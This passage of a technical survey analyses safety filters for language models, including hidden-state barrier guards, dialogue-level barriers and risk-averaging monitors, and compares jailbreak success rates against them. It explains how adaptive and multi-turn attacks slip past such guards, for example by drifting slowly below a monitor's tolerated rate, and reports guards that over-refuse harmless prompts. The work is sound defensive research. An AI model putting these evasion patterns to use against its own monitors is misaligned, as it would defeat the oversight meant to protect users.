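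They ran 150 trials without a disturbance and 40 at each level of disturbance, all from starting states that met the theorem's conditions. The nominal action was zero, so the first token would have stayed still without a filter. They compared their filter with the plain filter of Silvestre and colleagues.

| Measure | Plain filter | Filter with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
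| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Boundary crossed, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Margin breached, no disturbance | – | 1.3% |
| Boundary crossed, δ = 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Margin breached, δ = 0.10 | – | 42% |
| Boundary crossed, δ = 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The closest approaches to the boundary are good evidence that a filter without a margin lets clearance shrink. With the plain filter, the score fell below 0.1 in at least half of the trials, even though nothing was pushing the first token towards harm. The score never crossed the boundary under either filter without a disturbance, so the extra clearance affected safety only when there was one.

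At δ = 0.10, the margin cut the number of crossings from 22 of 40 trials to 7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At δ = 0.20, there were 31 crossings without the margin and 26 with it, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance in 40 trials. A fixed margin helps against disturbances of about the size it can absorb, but soon stops helping against larger ones.

Singh and colleagues tested the plain filter only with its limit at h = 0, not at 0.1 or 0.3. The results therefore support having a buffer, but they don't show that the infinite penalty is a better way to get one than moving the limit.

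The disturbance also doesn't model a jailbreak. An adversary chose it within the bound δ, but it acted only on the correction to the first token, whereas an altered prompt changes the other tokens and the starting state.

Keeping the margin took about 56 times as much control effort in this test. On a circle, the effort is the speed at which the filter turns the first token. A steady 24.2 radians per unit of depth would turn it almost four full times over one unit. The required rate alone can't easily explain this much effort, since it never exceeds 0.117 between the margin and the target. Singh and colleagues expect the extra effort to be concentrated at low clearance. Weak control authority probably also contributes, because the correction formula divides by the authority, so the correction grows without limit as the authority approaches zero. The overall figure doesn't separate the effects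 of low clearance and weak authority. If corrections to a real model had a maximum size, the constraint might have no solution, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee for that case.

In two of the 150 undisturbed trials, the score fell below the margin, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the filter updates its correction continuously, but the simulation held the correction constant between updates. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause because the constraint changes very steeply near the margin, but they didn't rerun the trials with shorter intervals to check. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) describes the same kind of failure in ordinary filters, which can chatter or break their constraints where the control has almost no effect on the score.

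A buffer for the time between updates is hard to combine with unlimited corrections. In one bound from *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, the buffer is proportional to the interval between updates and grows with the largest correction allowed. A larger correction moves the system further before the next update and increases the error per unit of distance. Once corrections account for most of the movement, doubling their maximum size roughly quadruples the buffer, and with no maximum there is no finite buffer. Yet the theorem of Singh and colleagues assumes that corrections can be as large as necessary. A simulation can use shorter intervals, but a filter that acts once per layer can't update more often because a finished transformer has a fixed number of layers.

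The simulation didn't confirm the disturbance budget either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They used a single set of parameters and a classifier simple enough to write in one line. They leave pretrained models, even one as old as GPT-2, to future work because separate layers, layer normalisation and causal masking (which lets a token attend only to earlier ones) don't yet fit the continuous model.

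## A learned hidden-state barrier under fixed and adaptive attacks

*BarrierSteer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, already runs on pretrained models, unlike the filter of Singh and colleagues. Tran and colleagues found that known attacks almost never worked against it. An adaptive attack succeeded on fewer than 2% of requests with one model and on about half with another.

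### Learning the score from labelled answers

BarrierSteer learns its safety score from examples. Tran and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for testing attacks and defences, and set 80 aside for the final test. They ran nine known attacks on the other 320 and saved the model's hidden state at layer 20 for every token of every answer. A separate classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and each token's hidden state got the label of its answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model.

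Labels of this kind are rough because, if an unsafe answer opens with a harmless sentence, the tokens of that sentence count as unsafe examples. The hidden state also carries information about the prompt, so a score could fit the labels partly by using information about the request. Lenin and colleagues found this shortcut in an early version of their guard.

Four small neural networks each compute a score from the hidden state z, and a state counts as safe only if all four scores are at least zero. Let h(z) be the lowest of the four. Training minimises the total penalty over all examples:

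safe example: the sum of max(0, −hᵢ(z)) over the four scores

unsafe example: max(0, h(z) + m_train)

The training margin m_train applies only to unsafe examples. They incur a penalty until they score −m_train or lower, while a safe example incurs none once all its scores reach zero. Training therefore pushes known harmful states away from the boundary but doesn't require any clearance for safe ones. After training, the guard runs with m = 0.

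### Correcting the hidden state

While the model writes, the guard computes the score for each new token and does nothing as long as it is zero or more. If the score is negative, the guard works out how far the hidden state has moved since the previous token, v = z(now) − z(before). It then finds the closest movement u that meets the CBF condition:

minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇h·u ≥ −α·h

The corrected state is z(before) + u. The guard first merges the four scores into one smooth score slightly below the lowest of them. That leaves a single constraint, so the closed-form solution for ordinary safety filters applies.

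If the score is roughly linear over the step, a corrected state scores

h(before) + α·|h(now)|

If the score drops from 0.1 to −0.5 in one token, the correction brings it back to 0.105 with α = 0.01 and to 0.15 with α = 0.1, so even a weak setting undoes a sudden fall. If the score was already −0.5 and stays there, the correction raises it only to −0.495 with α = 0.01, to −0.45 with α = 0.1 and to 0 with α = 1. α therefore matters most when the text starts on the unsafe side, and the attacker writes the start. Because this guard acts only below zero, α sets how fast the score recovers but doesn't limit how fast it falls toward zero inside the safe set.

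Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local approximation, a merged score of zero or more stays at zero or above, and each correction multiplies a violation by at most e^(−α). At that minimum rate, halving a violation would take about 69 corrections at α = 0.01 and 7 at α = 0.1. This calculation assumes that the text continues from the corrected state, but a transformer computes the next token's state at layer 20 from the text and the layers below, which the correction doesn't change. An earlier correction can affect the next score only through the token the model chose. Tran and colleagues present the approximation as valid for one step only, and their guard recomputes the score at every token.

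The guarantee covers only the learned score, not whether the text is harmful. Tran and colleagues rule out a worst-case guarantee for text, because no finite training set covers every hidden state and because later layers can turn a state that scores as safe into unsafe text.

### Nine known attacks and one adaptive attack

The tests used four open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For the fixed test, Tran and colleagues combined the 80 held-out requests with the same nine attack methods used to produce the training data. They used the adaptive attack only for testing.

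*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced BarrierSteer's closest rival, SaP (Safety Polytope). SaP converts the hidden state into a longer list of numbers and sets linear limits on them. In this comparison it used 30 limits. When a state breaks a limit, SaP searches for a nearby state that meets them all, using 100 small optimisation steps. The search took 191 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 2.4 for BarrierSteer's closed-form formula. One set of answers took 35 seconds to generate without a guard, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

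The table gives attack success rates in percent. The fixed-attack figures are averages over the nine attacks, and the ± values are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | Fixed, no guard | Fixed, SaP | Fixed, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no guard | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 70 | 67 | 53 ± 23 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 74 | 70 | 19.6 ± 2.6 |
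| Llama2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 72 | 76 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 62 | 63 | 24.8 ± 1.8 |

The fixed results don't predict the adaptive ones. Gemma-2 has the lowest fixed rate and the highest adaptive rate. The share of unsafe training examples doesn't explain the difference, since they made up 24% of the hidden states for Gemma-2 and under 4% for Llama2.

Llama2 may simply be easy to protect. A short safety reminder added to the prompt lowered its adaptive rate to 2%, almost as low as BarrierSteer did. But the reminder also raised refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts from 42% to 68%, compared with only 43% for BarrierSteer.

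The table also makes BarrierSteer look more effective than it was at the stated strength. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01 for this comparison, but in their full results only the Qwen2 figures match that strength. The other three rows match α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma-2 (slightly more often than without a guard), 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama2. On Gemma-2, the rate stayed between 53% and 73% at all seven strengths they tried and did not fall steadily, so there is little evidence that BarrierSteer protects this model against the adaptive attack.

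SaP made almost no difference to the adaptive attack on any of the four models. Chen and colleagues had reported that adaptive attacks on Llama2 with SaP succeeded 2% of the time, but in the retest they succeeded 76% of the time. Tran and colleagues say their SaP figures may differ from the published ones because they tested on requests that weren't in the training data, while some earlier settings reused training requests. That may not fully explain such a large gap, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar result in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They used SaP only as a detector and gave the attacker full access to the model and the guard. SaP flagged none of the attack prompts, and the attack obtained a harmful answer 62% of the time on Llama2-7B and 92% on Vicuna-7B.

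### What a stronger correction costs

Tran and colleagues varied α on every model. The next table shows the results for Qwen2-1.5B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems. Higher scores are better on both. All figures are percentages.

| α | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23.89 | 62 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
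| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.8 ± 9.3 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.8 ± 1.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.7 ± 13.6 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.7 ± 5.0 | 66.5 | 45.9 | 11.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.3 ± 2.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 9.3 ± 11.0 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.7 ± 1.2 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

The fixed attacks worked less than 1% of the time at every strength α, so an operator would have reason to raise α only to defend against the adaptive attack. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 cut adaptive ASR by more than half with almost no downside. Raising it further to 0.3 cut adaptive ASR from 24.8% to 1.3%, but over-refusal rose from 29% to 70% and MMLU fell from 55.7% to 43.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost about two-fifths of its MMLU score above chance.

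The adaptive-attack figures are noisy. At α = 0.1 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and the rate rises again to 9.3% at 0.5. The differences between settings from 0.1 upwards could easily be due to chance. The rise in over-refusal is much clearer, although over-refusal also varied by 22 points between runs at 0.1.

GSM8K accuracy had already halved at the weakest setting, where little else changed except the success rate of fixed attacks. SaP and two methods that edit hidden states in a fixed direction also left this model at 12 to 13% on GSM8K. Such different methods are unlikely to do the same damage, so the drop may come from something in their shared test setup.

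The cost also depends partly on how the guard combines its four scores. In a variant that corrects for only the two worst scores, α = 0.3 gave an adaptive rate of 0.8% and kept MMLU at 54.6%, but over-refusal was still 70%. The MMLU loss was therefore avoidable on this model, but both versions refused harmless prompts.

The trade-off looks different on each model. On Llama2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 19% to 1.6% with no visible downside. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 10%. The adaptive attack success rate fell from 20% to 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points at the higher setting.

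In every run, the guard intervened only when the score was below zero, and α changed only how strongly it intervened. None of these figures therefore measures the drawbacks of a safety margin. Measuring them would require holding α fixed and raising m to create a buffer inside the boundary.

One other setting comes closer to a margin, probably by accident. The merged score lies below the lowest of the K separate scores by up to

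ln(K)/κ

where κ controls how sharply the guard focuses on the worst score. The gap reaches this size when all the scores are equal, and the correction then aims for that much clearance instead of zero. With four scores and the usual κ = 100, the gap is at most 0.014. Tran and colleagues also tried κ = 1 on Gemma-2, where it can reach 1.39. MMLU fell to 44%, compared with 71% at κ = 100, and the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time at both settings. On this model, then, aiming deeper into the safe set was expensive and did nothing visible against the attack. This is only weak evidence against a margin, because in the published algorithm the guard still acts only after one of the scores has fallen below zero, and a low κ also changes the direction of the correction.

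Tran and colleagues also trained 14 separate scores on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm, and merged them. Harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.86%, compared with an average of 4.7% when each score was used alone. They take this as evidence that an operator can combine separately trained scores. But they used κ = 0.01, at which the gap can reach 264 by the same formula. With κ at 5 or more, the harmful rate was between 7.6% and 9.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a far stronger push. The test used α = 1 and measured only harmfulness, so the guard may also have suppressed many harmless answers.

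### Thin clearance, a weak correction or a wrong score

An adaptive attack can beat this guard in three ways, which could be distinguished by the lowest score each harmful answer received before correction. If that score was just above zero, a small margin would have triggered the guard. If it was far above zero, the score was badly wrong about harm, and a margin wide enough to help would block a lot of harmless text. If it was below zero, the guard flagged the answer but the correction was too weak. Tran and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded but not these scores, so which explanation applies can't be determined from their results.

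Chen and colleagues kept SaP's score but varied what the guard did with it, using the same limits either to steer the answer or to cut it off with a refusal. Under the adaptive attack on Ministral-8B, steering let through 14% of requests and refusal let through none, which suggests that the steering was too weak. On Qwen2-1.5B, steering let through 100% and refusal still let through 90%. There the score failed to detect the harm, so no correction could have stopped those requests.

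On Ministral, refusal also cut the MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to guessing, so the guard was evidently flagging a lot of harmless text too. A guard that refuses nearly everything will stop attacks even if its score is poor. The 14% for steering may also make the defense look better than it is, because Chen and colleagues found that SaP can make this model's answers incoherent under attack, and incoherent text rarely counts as a successful jailbreak.

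Tran and colleagues ran a similar comparison for BarrierSteer on Gemma-2, but only with the fixed attacks. They kept the learned score as a trigger and replaced the computed correction with a fixed one. With the two fixed corrections they tried, the attacks succeeded 12.5% and 18.2% of the time, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer and 19.5% with no guard. This shows that the choice of correction matters when the score flags the harm. Repeating the test under the adaptive attack, with refusal as one of the corrections, would help explain why the guard fails on this model.

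Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, directly measured the scores of a simpler guard, a linear classifier that reads a middle layer of Vicuna-7B once, before the model answers, and blocks the prompt if the score is bad. The guard blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. In the sign convention used here, the smallest clearance among those 300 was 5.3, so a margin of 5 would have caught none of them. Even without a margin, the guard blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

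The attack gained nothing by moving a prompt further inside the limit than necessary, but its prompts ended up further inside anyway, perhaps because the wording that gets the model to comply also makes a prompt look harmless to this classifier. Prompts optimised against other safeguards, or against none, passed almost as easily. Of all 800 prompts, including those optimised against the classifier itself, it blocked 30.

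This is good evidence that a score on hidden states can be wrong by far more than any practical margin. It isn't conclusive for BarrierSteer, which steers instead of blocking and uses a nonlinear score that covers the answer as well as the prompt.

The same study shows that a block rate can be misleading. On Llama-2, the retrained classifier blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. Without a guard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so nearly all the blocked attacks would probably have failed anyway.

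Other recent tests found that hidden-state guards often fail under adaptive attack, though they report only whether a prompt passed, not by how much. Besides SaP, Zhang and colleagues attacked two detectors that read hidden states and one that reads gradients, tailoring an attack to each. On Vicuna-7B, none of the three flagged any attack prompts, and on Llama2-7B they flagged between 4% and 28%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against another hidden-state guard from a reported 0% to as much as 53%, or 31% with its correction step on. They also proposed a successor that held their strongest attack to a 7% success rate.

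Zhang and colleagues also propose a replacement that tracks which harmless examples a prompt resembles from layer to layer, instead of setting a limit at one layer. Their own tailored attack against it succeeded 17% of the time on Llama2-7B and 13% on Vicuna-7B. Derya and Sunar's successor also compares several layers. It may be harder to make a prompt look harmless at every layer than at one, but so far the only adaptive results for either guard come from its designers, as did the 2% for SaP.

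## How small permitted steps add up over tokens and turns

A conversation can end in harm even if every message and answer passed the guard's check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "safety drift", where each turn looks compliant while the conversation as a whole moves towards something unsafe.

Small steps add up partly because a retention factor below 1 protects only a share of the remaining clearance, so each step can use up some of it. The conversation also changes what counts as a normal next step. For example, if a guard compares each message with the previous one and allows the risk to rise by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ten rises of 0.1 can take the conversation from 0 to 1. A guard that scores each message separately can't detect that several harmless-looking answers add up to a harmful one, because it keeps no record of earlier messages.

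*NeuroFilter* (2026) tested safety classifiers on adversarial conversations with AI agents that handle private data. The classifier Llama Guard let 65% of the conversations through because each turn looked harmless. Classifiers that tracked the model's hidden states over several turns let none through.

An obvious remedy is to keep a running total of the risk. Statisticians have a standard method for this, the cumulative sum (CUSUM):

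C(k) = max(0, C(k−1) + s(k))

Here s(k) is the evidence from turn k, positive if the turn looks suspicious and negative if it looks harmless. The monitor raises an alarm when C passes a limit. If s is positive on average during an attack and not otherwise, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case detection delay.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a monitor on 6,000 conversations, 42% of which ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor caught 12% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the clean conversations. By these figures, about 37% of the flagged conversations were jailbreaks, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely to be a jailbreak than one picked at random. The harm came from the combination of requests, which the monitor missed because it scored each turn separately, and the running total of near-zero scores stayed near zero.

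### Repeated chance and steady drift

Long outputs are also risky for a reason that has nothing to do with drift. Suppose that a guard has a 0.1% chance of failing at each token and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is 9.5% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000.

Counting "at least one" failure makes sense when a single failure is enough to cause harm. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) applies this rule to whole turns, counting an attack as successful if any delivered turn was harmful, because a later block doesn't undo an earlier leak. A single bad token rarely completes a harmful answer, so the 63% is better read as the chance that an attacker gets an opening than as the chance of harm.

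Dependence between tokens can greatly change the chance that an answer contains a failure. If each token has a 0.1% chance of failing, a 1,000-token answer contains one failure on average, whether or not the failures cluster. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 divided by the average number of failures in the answers that have any. If those answers contain 20 failures each, only 5% of answers are affected. The chance ranges from 0.1%, if all the tokens of an answer fail together, to 100%, if every answer has exactly one failure.

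This clustering helps in ordinary use but not under attack. Suppose one prompt in ten has a failure rate of 1% per token and the others have none. The average rate is still 0.1%, and about 10% of answers to randomly chosen prompts contain a failure. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts gets a failure in almost every long answer.

With drift, the earlier text changes the chance of failure at the next token. If that chance starts at 0.01% and doubles every 100 tokens, the total chance of a failure is about 7% after 300 tokens and almost 100% after 1,000, so a test on short answers would miss most of the risk. Drift can also be deterministic. For example, a score that starts at 0.5 and loses 0.001 per token always reaches zero at token 500.

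Repeated chance and drift call for different defences. An operator can counter repeated chance by lowering the failure rate or limiting the number of attempts, but the conversation history doesn't help. A guard needs that history to counter drift. A tester could tell the two apart by comparing one long conversation with several fresh ones that use the same total number of messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that jailbreak research still mostly counts breaches at single turns and doesn't model how risk compounds.

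### A barrier over the whole dialogue

The neural barrier function of Hu and colleagues is the most direct attempt to apply control theory to drift between turns. It treats a conversation as a system whose state changes with every user message. A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers, q(k), and each response into another list, y(k). Two small neural networks, f and g, then describe how the dialogue evolves:

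x(k) = f(x(k−1), q(k))

y(k) = g(x(k), q(k))

The state x(k) is a list of 768 numbers that starts at zero and stands for the conversation so far. Training adjusts f and g until they predict the responses in recorded conversations.

A third network predicts how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, would grade the next response on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as unsafe. The safety score, with the sign used here, is

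h = (probability of the likeliest safe grade) − (probability of a 5)

A conversation whose grades slide from 1 to 4 has broken no rule, although it has moved most of the way.

The barrier itself is stricter than this score because it considers every message that the user might plausibly send next:

B(x) = (lowest h over all plausible next messages) − m

Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if B is positive now and would stay positive after any plausible next message. That would rule out drift, because a state already counts as unsafe if the next message could cause harm.

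Nobody can list all plausible messages, so the running filter checks only the message that arrives and blocks it unless h is greater than m. The proof still applies to this filter if every message is the most harmful one available, both for the current turn and for the next. An attacker who builds up slowly violates this assumption, because the early messages are deliberately mild.

Training partly compensates for this. One training term penalises states from which the next recorded message would score as unsafe, except in the last three turns of a conversation. Removing this term raised ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 12% to 24.5%. The success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, rose only from 36% to 38.5%.

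According to the equation for x(k), the state depends on the user's messages but not on the model's answers, so it would be the same at turn 4 whether the model refused or complied at turn 3. This makes the filter easy to move between models, and Hu and colleagues trained it on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and then used it with other models. But the state leaves out what the model has already revealed.

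### What a margin of 0.001 changed

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 harmful requests, with and without a margin. The first three rows of the table give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on the MMLU exam, counting blocked questions as wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, no guard | Llama-3-8B, m = 0 | Llama-3-8B, m = 0.001 | GPT-4o, no guard | GPT-4o, m = 0 | GPT-4o, m = 0.001 |
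|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 42.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 60.0 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| Crescendo | 45.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 26.0 |
| Opposite-day | 40.5 | 31.0 | 15.0 | 72.5 | 64.5 | 32.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.0 | 64.5 | 46.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 62.7 |

Without a margin, the filter stopped most ActorAttack conversations but did little against the other two attacks. A margin of 0.001 roughly halved their remaining success rates. On GPT-4o, a margin of 0.0001 made almost no difference.

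The exam results help explain why such a small margin has a surprisingly large effect. Raising m from 0 to 0.001 made Llama-3-8B lose about 27% of the questions it had answered correctly, so those harmless questions all had a clearance between 0 and 0.001. Attack messages evidently cluster in the same narrow range. Refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts barely rose, from 8.7% to 9.6%, so the margin mainly affected general knowledge questions, which are unlike the conversations in the training data.

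One published example shows the same crowding within a single attack. The clearances of its six messages were 0.557, 0.623, 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.217 and −0.0002. The filter blocked the sixth message. The attacker's replacement had a clearance of 0.0009 and passed, though the judge gave the response only a 3. With m = 0.001, the filter would have blocked the replacement too. The clearances didn't fall steadily, so a guard watching for a downward trend would have had little to detect.

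The filter also lowered attack success rates on newer models. On GPT-5, Crescendo's rate fell from 35% to 15% and ActorAttack's from 35.5% to 4%, while XSTest refusals rose from 5.2% to 12.2%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo's rate fell only from 37% to 30%. Against Red Queen, an attack absent from its training data, the filter did better in conversations with fewer turns, as expected if its errors build up. Hu and colleagues used existing attack methods and didn't optimise any of them against the filter.

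### An outside test with seven attacks

In August 2026, Miah and colleagues tested the released filter as a baseline for their own defence, *TRACE*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 120 harmful requests and seven multi-turn attacks, and set the filter's threshold to zero.

TRACE retrains the model to assess the whole conversation before each answer, rather than adding a separate guard. The model lists any signs of manipulation, rates how plausible a harmless reading and a hostile reading each are, and scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. It then answers, answers within limits, or declines. The training data contained 4,000 adversarial conversations and about 3,000 harmless ones.

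The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Which defence trained on it | No guard | Neural barrier, m = 0 | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | TRACE | 90.8 | 85.8 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | both | 74.2 | 60.0 | 14.2 |
| ActorAttack | both | 45.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | TRACE | 98.3 | 87.4 | 21.7 |
| ICON | TRACE | 86.7 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| FITD | neither | 80.8 | 74.2 | 20.0 |
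| AMA | neither | 48.3 | 31.7 | 19.2 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 50.6 | 14.5 |

The neural barrier's average of 50.6% combines very different results. The barrier almost stopped ActorAttack and ICON but hardly affected X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks. Training on an attack doesn't explain the difference, because Crescendo was in the training data and still succeeded 60% of the time, while the barrier almost stopped ICON without having trained on it.

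The result agrees well with the original tests at the same threshold, although it looks like a failed replication. The filter cut Crescendo's success rate by about a fifth in both cases, from 45% to 36% on Llama-3-8B in Hu and colleagues' tests and from 74.2% to 60% in Miah and colleagues'. ActorAttack's success rate fell by roughly three-quarters or more in both. The much better figures that Hu and colleagues emphasise come from m = 0.001, which Miah and colleagues didn't try.

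Repeated attempts explain part of the high success rates. For Crescendo, Miah and colleagues allowed three conversations of up to ten rounds per request and counted a success if any of them worked. If the three were independent, a 60% success rate would mean about 26% per conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per request, and on the same model the neural barrier cut the success rate from 62.1% to 24%. On GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell from 71% to 19.4%. A 24% chance per attempt would become 56% over three independent attempts, so the two outside tests may disagree less than they seem to. The 56% would be lower in practice because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

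The number of retries matters because a blocked message doesn't end the conversation. *D-Judge* (2026), which compares several defences that keep a conversation history, also concludes that blocking individual turns isn't enough against multi-turn attacks. Miah and colleagues estimated the effort needed for each successful jailbreak, relative to the undefended model. The neural barrier multiplied that effort by only 1.1 to 1.5 for four of the attacks, but by 31 for ICON. TRACE multiplied it by 3 to 122.

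TRACE also complied fully with more of the harmless prompts (93.3%) than the undefended model (93.0%) or the neural barrier (87.5%). Nearly all of the barrier's loss came from one benchmark, PHTest, where compliance dropped from 93.2% to 82.5%.

These figures come from TRACE's designers, and five of the seven attacks were in its training data. On the other two, it let through about 20%, still well below the barrier's rates. TRACE does seem to use the conversation history, since it flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at turn 1 and 85% at turn 7, but in almost no harmless conversations at any turn. It writes about 250 extra tokens per turn in harmless conversations and about 520 under attack. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the list of signs could design messages that avoid them.

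### Tracking risk from token to token

Drift also happens within a single answer. Liu and colleagues tracked the hidden states of several models during jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, these states often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, but they moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote. Llama-2-7B's states took more than 37 tokens on average to move, while Vicuna-7B's moved almost at once.

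Their guard, TrajGuard, measures how much closer each hidden state is to typical harmful instructions than to typical harmless ones. It averages this risk over the last eight tokens and over eight layers of the model, and then blends the result with its previous estimate:

p(t) = ρ·p(t−1) + (1 − ρ)·(new average)

where ρ is the share of the old estimate that it keeps. If p stays at or above a limit for three tokens in a row, the guard pauses generation and a language model judges the text so far. If the verdict is "unsafe", the answer ends. If it is "safe", the guard resets its risk estimate and generation continues. The reset prevents a string of false alarms, but after a wrong verdict it also erases the evidence collected so far.

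Across twelve attacks, TrajGuard reduced the average success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B, and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. Qwen3Guard, which screened only the prompts, let through 7 to 9% of attacks on the same models, so it stopped more than TrajGuard on Mistral but fewer on the other three. TrajGuard had a clearer advantage in false alarms. On Vicuna, it increased the share of XSTest prompts refused by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for Qwen3Guard.

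Much of that advantage comes from the language-model judge. Without it, TrajGuard's false alarm rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 points instead of 1. Liu and colleagues didn't test the guard without its averaging, so their results don't show how much the averaging contributes. The results also don't show how the guard would perform against an attacker with full access who optimises the hidden states to avoid detection.

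Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) did test how much memory contributes in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*. Their guard, SEAT, generates four candidate answers in parallel and tracks the risk of each with the same kind of moving average. It refuses only when all four exceed the limit. On Vicuna-7B, four attacks succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time, and SEAT wrongly refused 3% of XSTest prompts.

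They then removed the averaging from a simplified version of the guard that no longer compared the four candidates with each other. Attack success fell slightly, from 2–10% to 0–4%, but wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 41% to 93%. The averaging therefore kept this guard from refusing harmless text whenever a single token looked bad, but didn't make it better at stopping attacks.

Averaging works here because it cancels random error. With ρ = 0.8, the moving average is about as steady as the mean of nine independent readings, with a third of the noise of one reading. Tan and colleagues prove that, for the same rate of false refusals, the upper bound on attack success is lower for the averaged score than for a single reading. But an error that an attacker causes at every token doesn't cancel. Tan and colleagues also note that attackers could adapt to the fixed threshold, and they tested only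 single-turn requests.

### Going back to an earlier point

Unlike a car's controller, a text guard can return to an earlier state. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model with a rollback that deletes recent tokens and lets the model try again. This works only if the operator holds those tokens back from the user.

Rollback restores clearance, but the prompt remains and may lead the model back to harmful text. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful continuation 80% of the time and the guard misses 5% of those. With a single attempt, harmful text gets through 4% of the time. If the guard rolls back after every detection and the model tries again until something passes, the figure rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or about 17%, because the attacker gets another attempt after each detection without having to resubmit the prompt.

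*RBCBF*, an ICML method, addresses this recurrence. It treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that built up along the way, and uses that accumulated risk to choose how far to roll back. It then changes the next-token probabilities under several safety rules at once, so the second attempt doesn't start with the same odds as the first. The abstract reports fewer harmful responses and much less recurrence than earlier rollback methods, but gives no figures. In the example above, cutting the chance of a harmful continuation after each rollback from 80% to 40% would lower the final figure from 17% to about 6.5%.

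### Whether memory can replace a margin

If the score captured everything relevant in the text so far, keeping it above a sufficient margin at every step would be enough, whatever path the text had taken, and the guard wouldn't need a separate memory. Memory helps when the score is noisy or misses something, such as harm spread over several turns. In both cases it reduces the score error η, so the guard needs a smaller margin.

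But even a score with memory has a limit, and text can still come very close to it. The best evidence is the neural barrier function, which has a memory of the user's messages. Adding a margin of 0.001 still roughly halved Crescendo's success rate.

Memory can even make a larger margin necessary, because an average reacts late. With ρ = 0.8 and a limit of 10, if a text's risk jumps from 0 to 12, the average doesn't reach the limit until the ninth token. TrajGuard typically stopped attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but the slowest took about 86.

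A moving average can also miss slow attacks. If every token has a risk of 9 and the limit is 10, the average stays at 9 and never raises an alarm. A running total would eventually raise one, but it would also raise one for a long harmless text with a risk of 1 per token. CUSUM avoids this by subtracting an allowance from the total at each step. With an allowance of 5, the harmless text's total stays at zero and the risky text's total grows by 4 per token, but a text with a risk of exactly 5 per token can continue indefinitely. Any guard with this kind of memory allows some rate of harm, and a patient attacker can stay below that rate.

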